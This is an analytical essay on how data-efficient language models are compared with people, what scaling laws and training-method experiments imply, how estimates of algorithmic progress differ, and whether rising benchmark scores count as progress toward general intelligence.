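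Replay during sleep avoids that problem, but it could not close the gap in word count by itself. Replaying the day's language for eight hours every night at 100 times normal speed would add 50 times the amount heard during 16 waking hours, but the gap is a factor of tens of thousands. Another commenter suggested that unconscious simulation might be orders of magnitude faster than real life, which Byrnes found implausible.

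Replay uses computation to get more out of old data. It adds no new information, so it does not count as data under the definition of data efficiency given above. It could therefore explain why people are data-efficient, but it is not a reason to deny that they are.

### Learning from the prompt

The objection most favourable to language models is that the comparison should begin after training. On this view, pre-training corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and in-context learning to an adult learning something new. orbital-decay calls in-context learning the "direct equivalent" of human learning, because a model can work from a few examples or even one, and can learn a new programming language this way. The LessWrong essay also notes that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its documentation once.

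The results on ARC-AGI-3 support this view. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people did when it used its maker's memory features. In that setting, a trained model is at least about as data-efficient as a person.

Training still limits what a model can learn in context. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on 88 billion tokens of text, filtered to exclude anything American schools teach after fifth grade (around age 11). In-context learning improved the models' performance on material within the curriculum, but made no meaningful difference on more advanced material. The largest model had only 5 billion weights, so a much larger one might do better. But the result suggests that fast learning from a prompt depends on having already learned related things, which took current models trillions of tokens.

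People also depend on earlier learning, so comparing a trained model with an educated adult is a fair test of how quickly each can learn a new task. It leaves out how much language each had to take in beforehand, which the comparison of word counts measures.

### What happens after the conversation

In-context learning also differs from human learning in how long it lasts. A person who works out an unfamiliar game remembers what they learned and may be better at the next one. A language model's weights are frozen, so it loses what it learned once the record of play is no longer in its prompt, unless someone has stored it elsewhere.

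Bouchard argues that this is a serious limitation, because real opponents and jobs keep changing. AlphaStar could beat a professional in a best-of-five match, but Bouchard thinks the professional would win a best-of-100 match spread over a month, by finding weaknesses that AlphaStar could not adapt to fix. AlphaStar never played such a match, though some top players suspected that its results levelled off because the same few opponents kept playing it and learned how to beat it.

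Unlike AlphaStar, a language model can write notes for itself, which software can return to it in a later session. This already makes a large difference within a game, as Astra's scores with and without its maker's memory features show. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, but the model has to reread them each time, and they take up limited space in the prompt. They may also work less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

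The alternative is to put the lesson into the weights through further training, but a handful of examples that is enough in a prompt may be far too few to train on. In the Transcript Desk transcript, one of the Gemini leaders said they had expected more progress on continual learning by 2026. The group also discussed a model that would improve through experience by updating a store of knowledge rather than its weights. Systems of this kind already worked, but not well enough for everyone to want to use them.

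For many jobs, this gap in data efficiency matters little. Patel points out that a company can train a model very inefficiently and still make money, because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The gap matters more where examples are scarce. Bouchard gives the example of psychotherapy, where privacy leaves almost no recordings of sessions to train on. A model might learn a lot from a supervisor's comments on a single session, but it would need a way to remember them when the next patient arrived.

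## Whether training has become more data-efficient

The comparisons with people measure a gap at one moment. Finding out whether it has narrowed means comparing newer training methods with older ones.

Researchers usually express the difference as a data-efficiency multiplier:

multiplier = tokens the reference method needs to reach a given result / tokens the new method needs to reach it

Some papers give the share of tokens saved instead. A saving of 30% is a multiplier of 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, and a saving of 50% is a multiplier of 2. Both figures depend heavily on the reference method, because an ordinary method looks efficient next to a poor one.

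The "given result" is usually a level of loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 3.75 typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 43, compared with about 1 in 24 at a loss of 3.17.

### What a larger model can save

A larger model usually learns more from the same text, so size is one way to save data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to their losses, the Chinchilla scaling law:

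loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set are, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of weights in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- A and a describe how the loss falls as the model grows. The original estimate of a is 0.34.
- B and b do the same for the training text. The original estimate of b is 0.28.

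Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Making the model 1% larger lowers the second term by about 0.34%, but it leaves room for 1% less text, which raises the third term by about 0.28%. At the best split, the two effects cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The second term is then b/a times the third, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the model grow without limit. The second term disappears, so the developer can cut the text from D to a smaller amount, D*, at which the third term alone equals the old total:

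B/D*^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D* = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the original constants, this limit is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the limit to about 7. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in model size. With the original constants, a model ten times the best size needs 3.7 times less text, and one a hundred times the best size needs 6 times less.

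A gap of thousands or more is far outside this range. If the law holds, extra size alone will never let a model learn from as few words as a child hears. That would take a method with a smaller B or a larger b. For example, with b at 0.28, a new method would have to divide B by about 7 to need a thousand times less text.

Developers have mostly done the opposite, training smaller models on more text, because a small model takes less computing to run. The Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 tokens per weight, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers now train some models on 2,000 tokens per weight. By the same formula, a model half the best size needs about 2.4 times as much text to reach the same loss. Today's training sets are therefore so large partly because developers chose to use more data to save computing when the model runs.

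### Training on a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues asked how to train the best possible model from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing. They expect this question to become pressing because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used for pre-training grows fourfold.

Every method in their main experiment trained on the same 200 million tokens of web text. The baseline was the standard practice of using a larger model and going through the text several times. This soon stopped helping because the models began to memorise the text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, and the baseline's best loss was 3.75.

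Their first improvement was far more weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then kept falling as models got larger, along a curve that levels off at 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The reference would need 2.29 times as much text to match that loss.

The second improvement was to train several models, each with its own random starting weights and text order, and average their predictions. For infinitely many infinitely large models, the curve levels off at 3.17, and the multiplier is 5.17.

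Both multipliers are extrapolations. The best single model the researchers actually trained had a multiplier of 2.09, and their best group, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, reached 3.75. These gains come on top of whatever the reference had already gained from size and repetition. A single small model trained on text from a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit, so a user doesn't have to run the whole group after training.

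The researchers also continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. However, the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use the same improved settings, which alone had raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

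*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports larger multipliers from only 100 million tokens. The researchers train a model with 1.8 billion weights in short cycles, each covering the text twice. Each cycle starts with large changes to the weights, which push the model away from the solution it had reached. The changes then get smaller until the model settles on a new solution, and the program saves a copy. Each new copy learns partly from the text and partly from the previous copy's predictions. Finally, the researchers combine the copies' predictions, using a little held-out text to decide how much each copy should count.

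The paper uses nanochat, a simple open-source program for training language models, as its reference. It gives the last three multipliers in the table below, and the first two are calculated in the same way from its reported losses.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Tokens nanochat needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one pass through the text | 3.802 | 230 million | 2.3 |
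| One model, four passes | 3.365 | 400 million | 4.0 |
| Eight models, 32 passes each, averaged | 3.048 | 1 billion | 10 |
| q0, 256 passes in total | 3.003 | 1.2 billion | 12 |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 2.987 | 1.29 billion | 12.9 |

So the new method improves on ordinary averaging by a factor of only about 1.3. Most of the 12.9 multiplier comes from repetition, averaging and a better starting point than nanochat. On three simple benchmarks the multiplier is 16, but ordinary averaging already reaches 12.2.

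Matching what nanochat gets from 1.29 billion tokens takes 960 passes through 100 million tokens, or 96 billion tokens processed, which requires far more computing. This still counts as a real gain in data efficiency, as it does when a person replays memories.

Another approach is to rewrite the text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) used an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to rephrase each document up to 32 times. Adding the new versions to 200 million tokens of real text gave a multiplier of 1.48. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised it to 1.64. The best method inserted passages of reasoning into the original document to connect each part to the next, and gave a multiplier of 1.80.

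These multipliers count only the original text. The model that rewrote it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the original text contains, and some of that model's knowledge presumably passed into the rewritten text. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain the whole gain, and that a model trained only on the original text could do the rewriting if it had enough data and computing power. They did not test this, because a model trained on so little text cannot follow instructions.

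### Larger training runs

*IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a model with 430 million weights that averaged 57.4% on five benchmarks after training on 72 billion tokens. SmolLM2-360M, a slightly smaller model, scored 58.6% after 4 trillion tokens, 56 times as many. But a model this small gains little from extra text. An earlier version of SmolLM2 scored 56.0% after 600 billion tokens, so the 56-fold difference in tokens overstates IMU-1's efficiency.

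The two models also learned from different text. Grigorev used strictly filtered educational material, synthetic textbooks and, toward the end, text in the form of instructions. A fairer test compared the IMU-1 model trained with and without the new methods on the same number of tokens. The new methods lowered the loss from 2.438 to 2.328, or by 4.5%. Achieving even a small fall in loss without them can take much more data. A rough conversion with the two sets of Chinchilla constants gives a multiplier between 3.5 and 6.5, far below 56.

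Researchers can also make a new method look good by tuning it carefully and the old one badly. This has happened with optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. Developers of new optimisers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that, compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the new optimisers were at most 1.4 times as fast for models under 1 billion weights and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

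The new optimisers may have needed better tuning too. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that they had a steady advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights when their settings were adjusted properly for each model size. That is still at the bottom of the range developers had claimed.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports the largest controlled experiment of this kind. It tests the effect of adding Canon layers to the standard design. These layers mix each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it, which gives the model a direct way to combine neighbouring words. They increase the number of weights by less than 0.2%. Allen-Zhu trained models with and without the layers on the same text in the same order, and tried the best settings for each.

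With 1 trillion tokens of training text, the layers saved about 25% of the tokens for a model with 1.3 billion weights, 32% for one with 3 billion and 28% for one with 8 billion. The measure was accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving. These savings correspond to multipliers between 1.3 and 1.5, with no sign of shrinking as models grow. In an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs mostly hid the benefit, so small experiments can also miss a real gain.

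Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such gains hold at the scale of those companies' models. Kim and colleagues found multipliers of about 5 at every size they tested, and their fitted curves imply that this would continue with more text. But their largest test used 1.6 billion tokens, and a training set of 40 trillion tokens is 25,000 times as large. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). But Allen-Zhu points out that the developers of two very large open models, Inkling and Marin, have since added similar layers. They presumably expected a benefit, though their decision doesn't show how much the layers save.

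### Estimates of progress since 2012

The best-known estimates of progress in AI training are much larger than these multipliers, but they measure efficiency in computing rather than data. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, or about 22,000 over the whole period.

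The computing needed for training depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text. If a new method lets a developer reduce both equally, a fourfold saving in computing means only a twofold saving in data. On that assumption, the amount of data required would have halved every 16 months, for a total saving in data of about 150-fold.

The assumption can fail badly. Before 2022, many developers followed an earlier scaling law, by Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured large models trained on relatively little text. According to the Chinchilla law, smaller models trained on more text could reach the same loss with less compute. The change made training more compute-efficient but less data-efficient.

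Ho and colleagues also tried to separate the two kinds of saving. Most of the progress seemed to come from needing less data, but Ho calls this "pretty weak evidence". The estimates were very uncertain, and small changes to the analysis sometimes reversed the result.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They removed recent improvements from a small Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and compared it with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Most of the individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, gave only a 7.9-fold gain at small scale.

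The Transformer's advantage grew as the researchers used more computing power. Extending the trend to 2023 budgets, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to the Transformer and a further 3.7-fold gain from adopting the Chinchilla recipe. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. The result depends on a bold extrapolation, since their largest models had only 29 million weights and the 2023 computing budgets were about 100,000 times larger than those in their experiments.

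When a new method's advantage over an older one grows with scale, progress can appear to continue even after the method stops changing. Suppose the Transformer is 10 times as efficient as the LSTM in small training runs and 100 times as efficient in large ones. A developer who simply trains larger Transformers then seems to gain another factor of 10 without changing the method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of modern models improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

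Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the yearly gain had reached about fourfold. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts this figure, which includes gains from running models more efficiently on their hardware. Byrnes suspects that some of these gains only keep new chips as busy as the old ones were, so adding them to the growth in computing counts them twice. Such gains save money and time but do not reduce the amount of data a model needs.

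Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes admits having no experience training language models and relies heavily on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

The newest estimate from Epoch AI's staff is Ho's personal best guess, from February 2026, of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Epoch AI's running list, *AI software progress*, includes no newer estimate of the yearly rate up to September. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher figure. It estimates how quickly developers can match an existing model with less computing, and finds a gain of 16 to 60 times a year. A commenter on the post objected that the result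 depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used far more computing than necessary.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Computing to reach a given level of text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Computing, from experiments and extrapolation | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Amodei | Computing, including more efficient use of hardware | 2025 | About 4 times |
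| MIRI | Computing to match an existing model on benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16–60 times |
| Ho | All training computing, including training after pre-training | 2026 | About 10 times |
| Byrnes | Efficiency of the learning algorithm, without the Transformer and Chinchilla | 2018–2026 | Under 1.3 times |

Much of the disagreement disappears once the estimates are side by side, because they concern different quantities. None of them is a data-efficiency multiplier.

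### Better data or better learning

A developer can reach the same score with fewer tokens by choosing better text. Suppose a tenth of the text in a trillion-token collection is useful for a particular test and the rest is spam. Removing the spam could give a multiplier of nearly 10, even though the model learns exactly as it did before.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the measured gains come from changes in the training data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text that suits the tasks people care about. Millidge suspects that Llama 2, from 2023, retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the much stronger Qwen3. Benchmarks don't cover such posts, so a model's scores don't suffer if it never learned about them.

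Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-weight model with Canon layers matched Llama 3.1 8B on a set of ten benchmarks after a fifteenth of the training tokens. But the layers themselves reduced the tokens needed by only about 28%, a factor of 1.4. A good part of the remaining factor of about 11 probably comes from the training text, which its makers had filtered and partly rewritten with language models. Llama 3.1 also had to learn things that the ten benchmarks don't test.

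Byrnes gives a similar breakdown for nanochat. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later nanochat reached the same benchmark score for $73, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, a better learning algorithm for 5, more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but they are Byrnes's guesses, chosen to show that such a split is plausible.

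Better data affects some of the historical estimates more than others. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, and Byrnes argues that choosing better training text helps only slightly with that. It helps much more on benchmarks, which are the basis of the highest estimates. Ho now thinks that better data explains most of the recent progress, partly because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, while a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold difference. Ho isn't sure that this explanation fits the measurements, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

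Several readers thought that Byrnes had underestimated the gains from better learning algorithms. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and credited a single new optimiser with a twofold gain. The controlled optimiser studies found a smaller gain, but the general point is fair. After such comments, Byrnes raised the estimate from between three- and fivefold to the present tenfold. Another reader argued that experiments on tiny models could easily miss gains that appear only at scale, as those from Canon layers did.

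The same critic pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test using about a tenth as much computation. Since Gopher used no synthetic data, the critic took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on 20 times as much text from books. Without a test of both methods on the same text, either explanation could be right.

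A further objection is that the line between data and algorithms is artificial, because better algorithms often produce the better data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself, so a better collection of games doesn't explain its success. The objection is strong when a system makes its own training data from only the rules of a game, but much weaker when the data comes from a larger model or from human experts, as it often does. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes most past improvements in data quality as extracting skill that already existed in people and the things they had made.

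Bouchard's claim is about data efficiency, so the relevant experiments are those that hold the training text fixed. They contradict "no progress" if it is taken literally. Data efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.4 with Canon layers at 1 trillion tokens, and by a factor of nearly 4 with averaged models at 200 million tokens. No published experiment has trained an older and a current leading model on the same text to measure how much all the changes together have improved learning.

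## What counts as progress toward general intelligence

Newer training methods need less text than older ones, and newer models solve puzzles and games that earlier models could not. Bouchard could accept both findings and still deny that language models have brought general intelligence any closer, because "progress" can mean at least four things.

| Sense of progress | Someone climbing a tree to reach the Moon | Language models by late 2026 |
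|---|---|---|
| An improvement on earlier systems | Yes | Yes, though the evidence is weaker for data efficiency |
| A smaller gap to human performance | Yes, by a tiny amount | Yes on unfamiliar puzzles and games, but not in the amount of training data |
| A step on a path that can reach the goal | No | Disputed |
| A new idea about the underlying problem | No | Disputed |

A system can make progress in one sense and not in another. AlexNot, the puzzle solver without a neural network, scores far below the best language models on ARC-AGI-2, but it is based on a different idea about how abstract reasoning works. Case and Danger present it as a proof of concept and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic programs. A larger version of an existing model might score higher without using any new idea.

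Even progress in the first sense depends on the measure. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra came top of an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. It scored 61 points, the same as its predecessor, on an index from another testing firm, Artificial Analysis.

Read in the first sense, "no progress" is false. In the third and fourth senses a critic can still defend it.

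### The argument behind the claim

Bouchard never sets the argument out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. Gains within a method can be real and still have a limit.
2. A method that cannot reach the goal brings it no closer.
3. Large language models are such a method.
4. Their gains are therefore not progress toward general intelligence.

Chess programs improved for decades. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of positions, but it could do nothing except play chess.

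The second is weaker than it looks, because a method that falls short on its own may become part of one that succeeds. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes Chollet's plan for AGI, in which a neural network suggests promising solutions and a symbolic search assembles them into a program. Without those suggestions, the search would have too many combinations to try. If the plan worked, deep learning would have been necessary but not sufficient.

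An AI with no original ideas could also help researchers find a better method faster by running experiments for them. According to the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considers Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. Bouchard dismisses the idea of AGI inventing itself as "supernatural thinking", since people would first have to invent an AI that can invent, but this objection doesn't apply to an assistant that only runs experiments.

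A limited method can also do harm if it draws effort away from better ones. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, where he made the remark, Chollet complained that OpenAI had caused leading companies to stop publishing their research and that language models were taking attention away from everything else. The remark predates o3, so it is poor evidence of what he thinks about 2026 models.

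Most of the disagreement is about step three. Bouchard supports it by arguing that making models more reliable takes exponentially more training data, while the supply of text is nearly exhausted. A critic can add that models forget what they learn during use, and that Chollet and colleagues found the models' reasoning reliable only in subjects that the training data covers well.

Defenders of language models point to the hidden games and the open mathematical problems, the kinds of task that critics expected them to fail. Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Exponential costs make one way of improving models expensive but don't prove that it will stop working, and success in games with fixed rules doesn't show that a model could keep learning in a job for years.

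Much also depends on what counts as an LLM. If the term covers only models that improve through more pre-training, the critics have a good case. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5, despite its great size, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet concluded in 2025 that scaling up pre-training would not produce flexible intelligence. Scores rose with what he calls test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each new problem as it works. If the term includes these later systems, as Bouchard uses it, step three has much less support.

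### Where the analogy comes from

The comparison between improving AI and climbing a tree to reach the Moon goes back at least to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, although Bouchard tentatively credits it to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

The computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as displacement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the Moon. He was objecting to the second sense of progress, which treats any reduction in distance as an advance.

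Dreyfus's brother Stuart used a monkey in his version of the idea. Melanie Mitchell, who did her doctorate under Hofstadter, quoted that version in a 2021 paper, which may be why the idea became associated with Hofstadter.

The "first-step fallacy" comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation. In the 1960s he complained that researchers who had made a computer do something for the first time tended to treat the remaining steps as a technical exercise. He thought getting from nothing to a little was much easier than getting from a little to doing the thing well. Dreyfus applied the phrase in a 2012 article, *A History of First Step Fallacies*, to the belief that AI research is on a continuum that ends in true AI, so that every improvement counts as progress toward it.

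Bar-Hillel's warning is mainly about how far away the goal is, and it could hold even if the approach is right. Bouchard needs Dreyfus's stronger claim that the approach may never reach the goal.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not a writing pen, and he thought no program could have enough knowledge of this kind. Current language models translate the sentence easily. He had mistaken a limit of the programs of his day, which relied on dictionaries and rules of grammar, for a limit of all programs.

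### When a climber learns that the tree is too short

The analogy of climbing a tree to reach the Moon illustrates step three of the argument but doesn't support it. The analogy is persuasive because everyone already knows the climb would fail. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, the tallest known tree is about 116 metres high, and biology and physics explain why no tree could grow much taller. Nobody knows how far away general intelligence is, or where the limits of language models lie.

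The comparison to climbing a tree to reach the Moon also makes the gains look smaller than they are. The tallest tree reaches about one three-millionth of the way there. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models went from scoring almost nothing to using fewer moves than the human baseline within six months. The change on that measure was not negligible, though general intelligence may still be far off.

Slowing progress can be a sign that an approach is near its limit, but it can also mislead. It would have been reasonable to conclude after GPT-4.5 that pre-training was near its limit. Yet language models still scored near zero on ARC-AGI-2 in mid-2025, and a year later the best of them had almost mastered it. The 2025 scores were therefore not the limit of the approach, unless the later models used a different one.

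Where possible, it is better to calculate how far an approach can go. The Chinchilla scaling law implies that making models larger can reduce the data they need by a factor of at most about seven to nine, far less than the gap in data efficiency between people and models. This calculation does not cover gains from new training methods.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system uses a new method or a refinement of an old one. Latent Space calls Astra "lightly looped". In a looped network, information passes through some of the same layers several times. If looping makes Astra a new kind of system, its success is little evidence of what ordinary language models could have done. If looping is a small refinement, language models have gone further than many critics expected. A critic who decides only after a success whether the system was really an LLM can keep step three whatever the evidence.

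### The example of image classifiers

Bouchard's clearest example of improvement without progress is image classification. Bouchard claims that the systems of 2025 are more data-efficient than those of 2015 but "no closer" to human sight.

Bouchard may have conceded too much here, because the claim about data efficiency holds only if both generations of classifiers trained on the same images. Many of the most accurate recent ones also trained on huge collections from outside ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs used to compare classifiers, so their higher scores may come more from extra data than from better learning.

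Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested something close to the second claim in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They compared classifiers with 90 people on images that were distorted or drawn in unusual styles. On most of the image sets, the best models were more accurate than the people, who saw each image only briefly. But the models still tended to get different images wrong than people did. Training on far more images often made the models' errors more like human ones.

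"No closer" is therefore wrong as a claim about accuracy on these images. It is easier to defend as a claim about how the systems process images, because their errors are unusual and the improvement took a large amount of data. The later failures on upside-down chairs also show that narrowing the gap on one set of strange images does not necessarily narrow it on another.

### From zero to something

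Chollet called o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 a "step-function increase" and said the model could adapt to new tasks in a way "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). But a few weeks later he described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, and said that failing it meant a "near-total inability" to adapt (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Bouchard replied that AI had long contained a "mustard seed" of this ability, and gave AlphaGo and AlexNet as examples. But Bouchard also suspected that Chollet was speaking only of language models, and the reference to the GPT family supports that reading. In that case neither example is relevant, because neither system is a language model.

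Among language models, the two views are easier to reconcile than they seem from the argument. According to tobycrisford, Chollet had described earlier models as combining dense coverage of a problem area with an extremely weak ability to generalise, so he thought they had some. An earlier model could have generalised a little by adapting familiar answers, without being able to work out a new solution to an unfamiliar problem. Chollet claims that o3 was the first of these models that could work out new solutions.

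It is difficult to establish whether GPT-4o had any fluid intelligence. Chollet has said that brute-force methods could solve about half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so GPT-4o's score of 5% might have required little or none. o3's score is much harder to explain that way.

Whether language models had just acquired fluid intelligence or had always had a trace of it mattered more in 2025 than it does now. If it was new, it was reasonable to ask how quickly it would grow, as tobycrisford did, whereas Bouchard could reasonably expect a trace that had always been there to stay small. The 2026 results favour tobycrisford, suggesting that the ability grew even allowing for practice on similar puzzles. On Bar-Hillel's view, this later growth is also more impressive than the initial ability, because getting started is the easy step.

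### A higher score without an explanation

Suppose a company trains a new model, its score on a reasoning test rises from 60% to 90%, and nobody can explain why. Philosophers of science would disagree about whether this is progress, because they define scientific progress differently.

Larry Laudan held that science progresses by solving problems. By that standard, the new model is progress if the problem was to build a machine that can do such puzzles, but not if it was to explain how intelligence works. On the second problem the model might even be a step backward, because Laudan counts any new conceptual problems that a success creates against progress.

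Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. On his account, learning that a particular kind of training produces a particular score is modest progress. But a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. If the test puzzles had leaked into the training data and researchers took the score as proof of better reasoning, their belief would not count as progress, even if the model did reason better.

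On a third account, developed by Karl Popper and later Ilkka Niiniluoto, science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. A score counts as progress only if it helps bring that about, for example by leading researchers to abandon the false belief that no network trained on text can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Unlike Bird's account, this one would count the change as progress even if researchers reached the true conclusion by luck.

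All three can therefore treat an unexplained score as some progress. Bouchard's view is closer to a fourth, Finnur Dellsén's view that science progresses by increasing understanding. But engineering often advances before understanding does. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the analysis of heat engines that led to thermodynamics. The early engines led to much better ones, though their builders could not have explained what limited their efficiency.

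Bouchard also cites the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that extending a trend without a theory of its cause amounts to believing in magic. Deutsch discusses Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects the farmer to keep feeding it because he has fed it every day so far. The chicken's prediction depends on an unstated explanation, that the farmer is kind. If he is fattening the chicken for slaughter, the same daily meals support the opposite prediction. In a 2012 essay, Deutsch compared hoping to build an AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are tall enough.

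This is a good objection to forecasts that assume scores will keep rising until they amount to AGI, but not to the claim that models have already improved, which requires no extrapolation. It also applies to pessimistic forecasts. Bouchard admits that it would be just as bad to infer from the lack of progress on the six problems that solving any of them will take centuries.

Forecasts based on a theory can also be wrong. ARC Prize based its failed prediction about action efficiency on the idea that models would need more exploration than people to solve a game.

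### Whether any result could refute the critic

If no measured gain can count as progress, no test result could prove Bouchard wrong. Bouchard treats only failure as conclusive, so scores can only support the sceptical view.

Bouchard argues that people should judge the research itself, and that they should understand an idea such as generalisation before looking for a way to measure it. Measuring too early produces bad substitutes, such as defining happiness by how often someone smiles in a day. This view is reasonable, and it leaves room for refutation by means other than scores. Chemistry, for example, eventually refuted alchemy by explaining why no furnace could turn lead into gold. A comparable explanation of why language models cannot become generally intelligent would be much stronger evidence than any low score.

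No one has given such an explanation, so the case rests on informed judgement. Bouchard accepts that people's impressions of the research may vary, and was willing to let an expert decide at least one of the six questions. Bouchard also offered Ben West a bet about learning from video that Bouchard could have lost, so the claim behind the bet can be tested.

A harder problem is that Bouchard does not seem to apply one standard. In May 2025, Bouchard's gut feeling was that all the well-known alternatives to scaling language models would fail, including AI researcher Yann LeCun's programme. Six months later, Bouchard named V-JEPA 2, which is based on LeCun's ideas, as a possible example of real progress. These judgements are consistent if a promising idea can count as progress even though it will probably fail. But then probable failure cannot rule out language models either. A critic would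 have to show that nothing in their development was a promising idea, and Chollet thinks test-time adaptation was one.

Chollet's opinion carries some weight because he was a prominent sceptic. Before o3, he told Patel that a system could beat ARC without being a step toward general intelligence if it violated the spirit of the test. He could have dismissed o3 on those grounds, but he called it a breakthrough.

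### Reactions to the September 2026 results

ARC Prize described GPT-6 Astra's performance as "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what leading models can do. In a comment in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it said the model had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. But it did not call Astra an AGI, and it had said when it released the test that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

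This caution fits its definition of AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite ends. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

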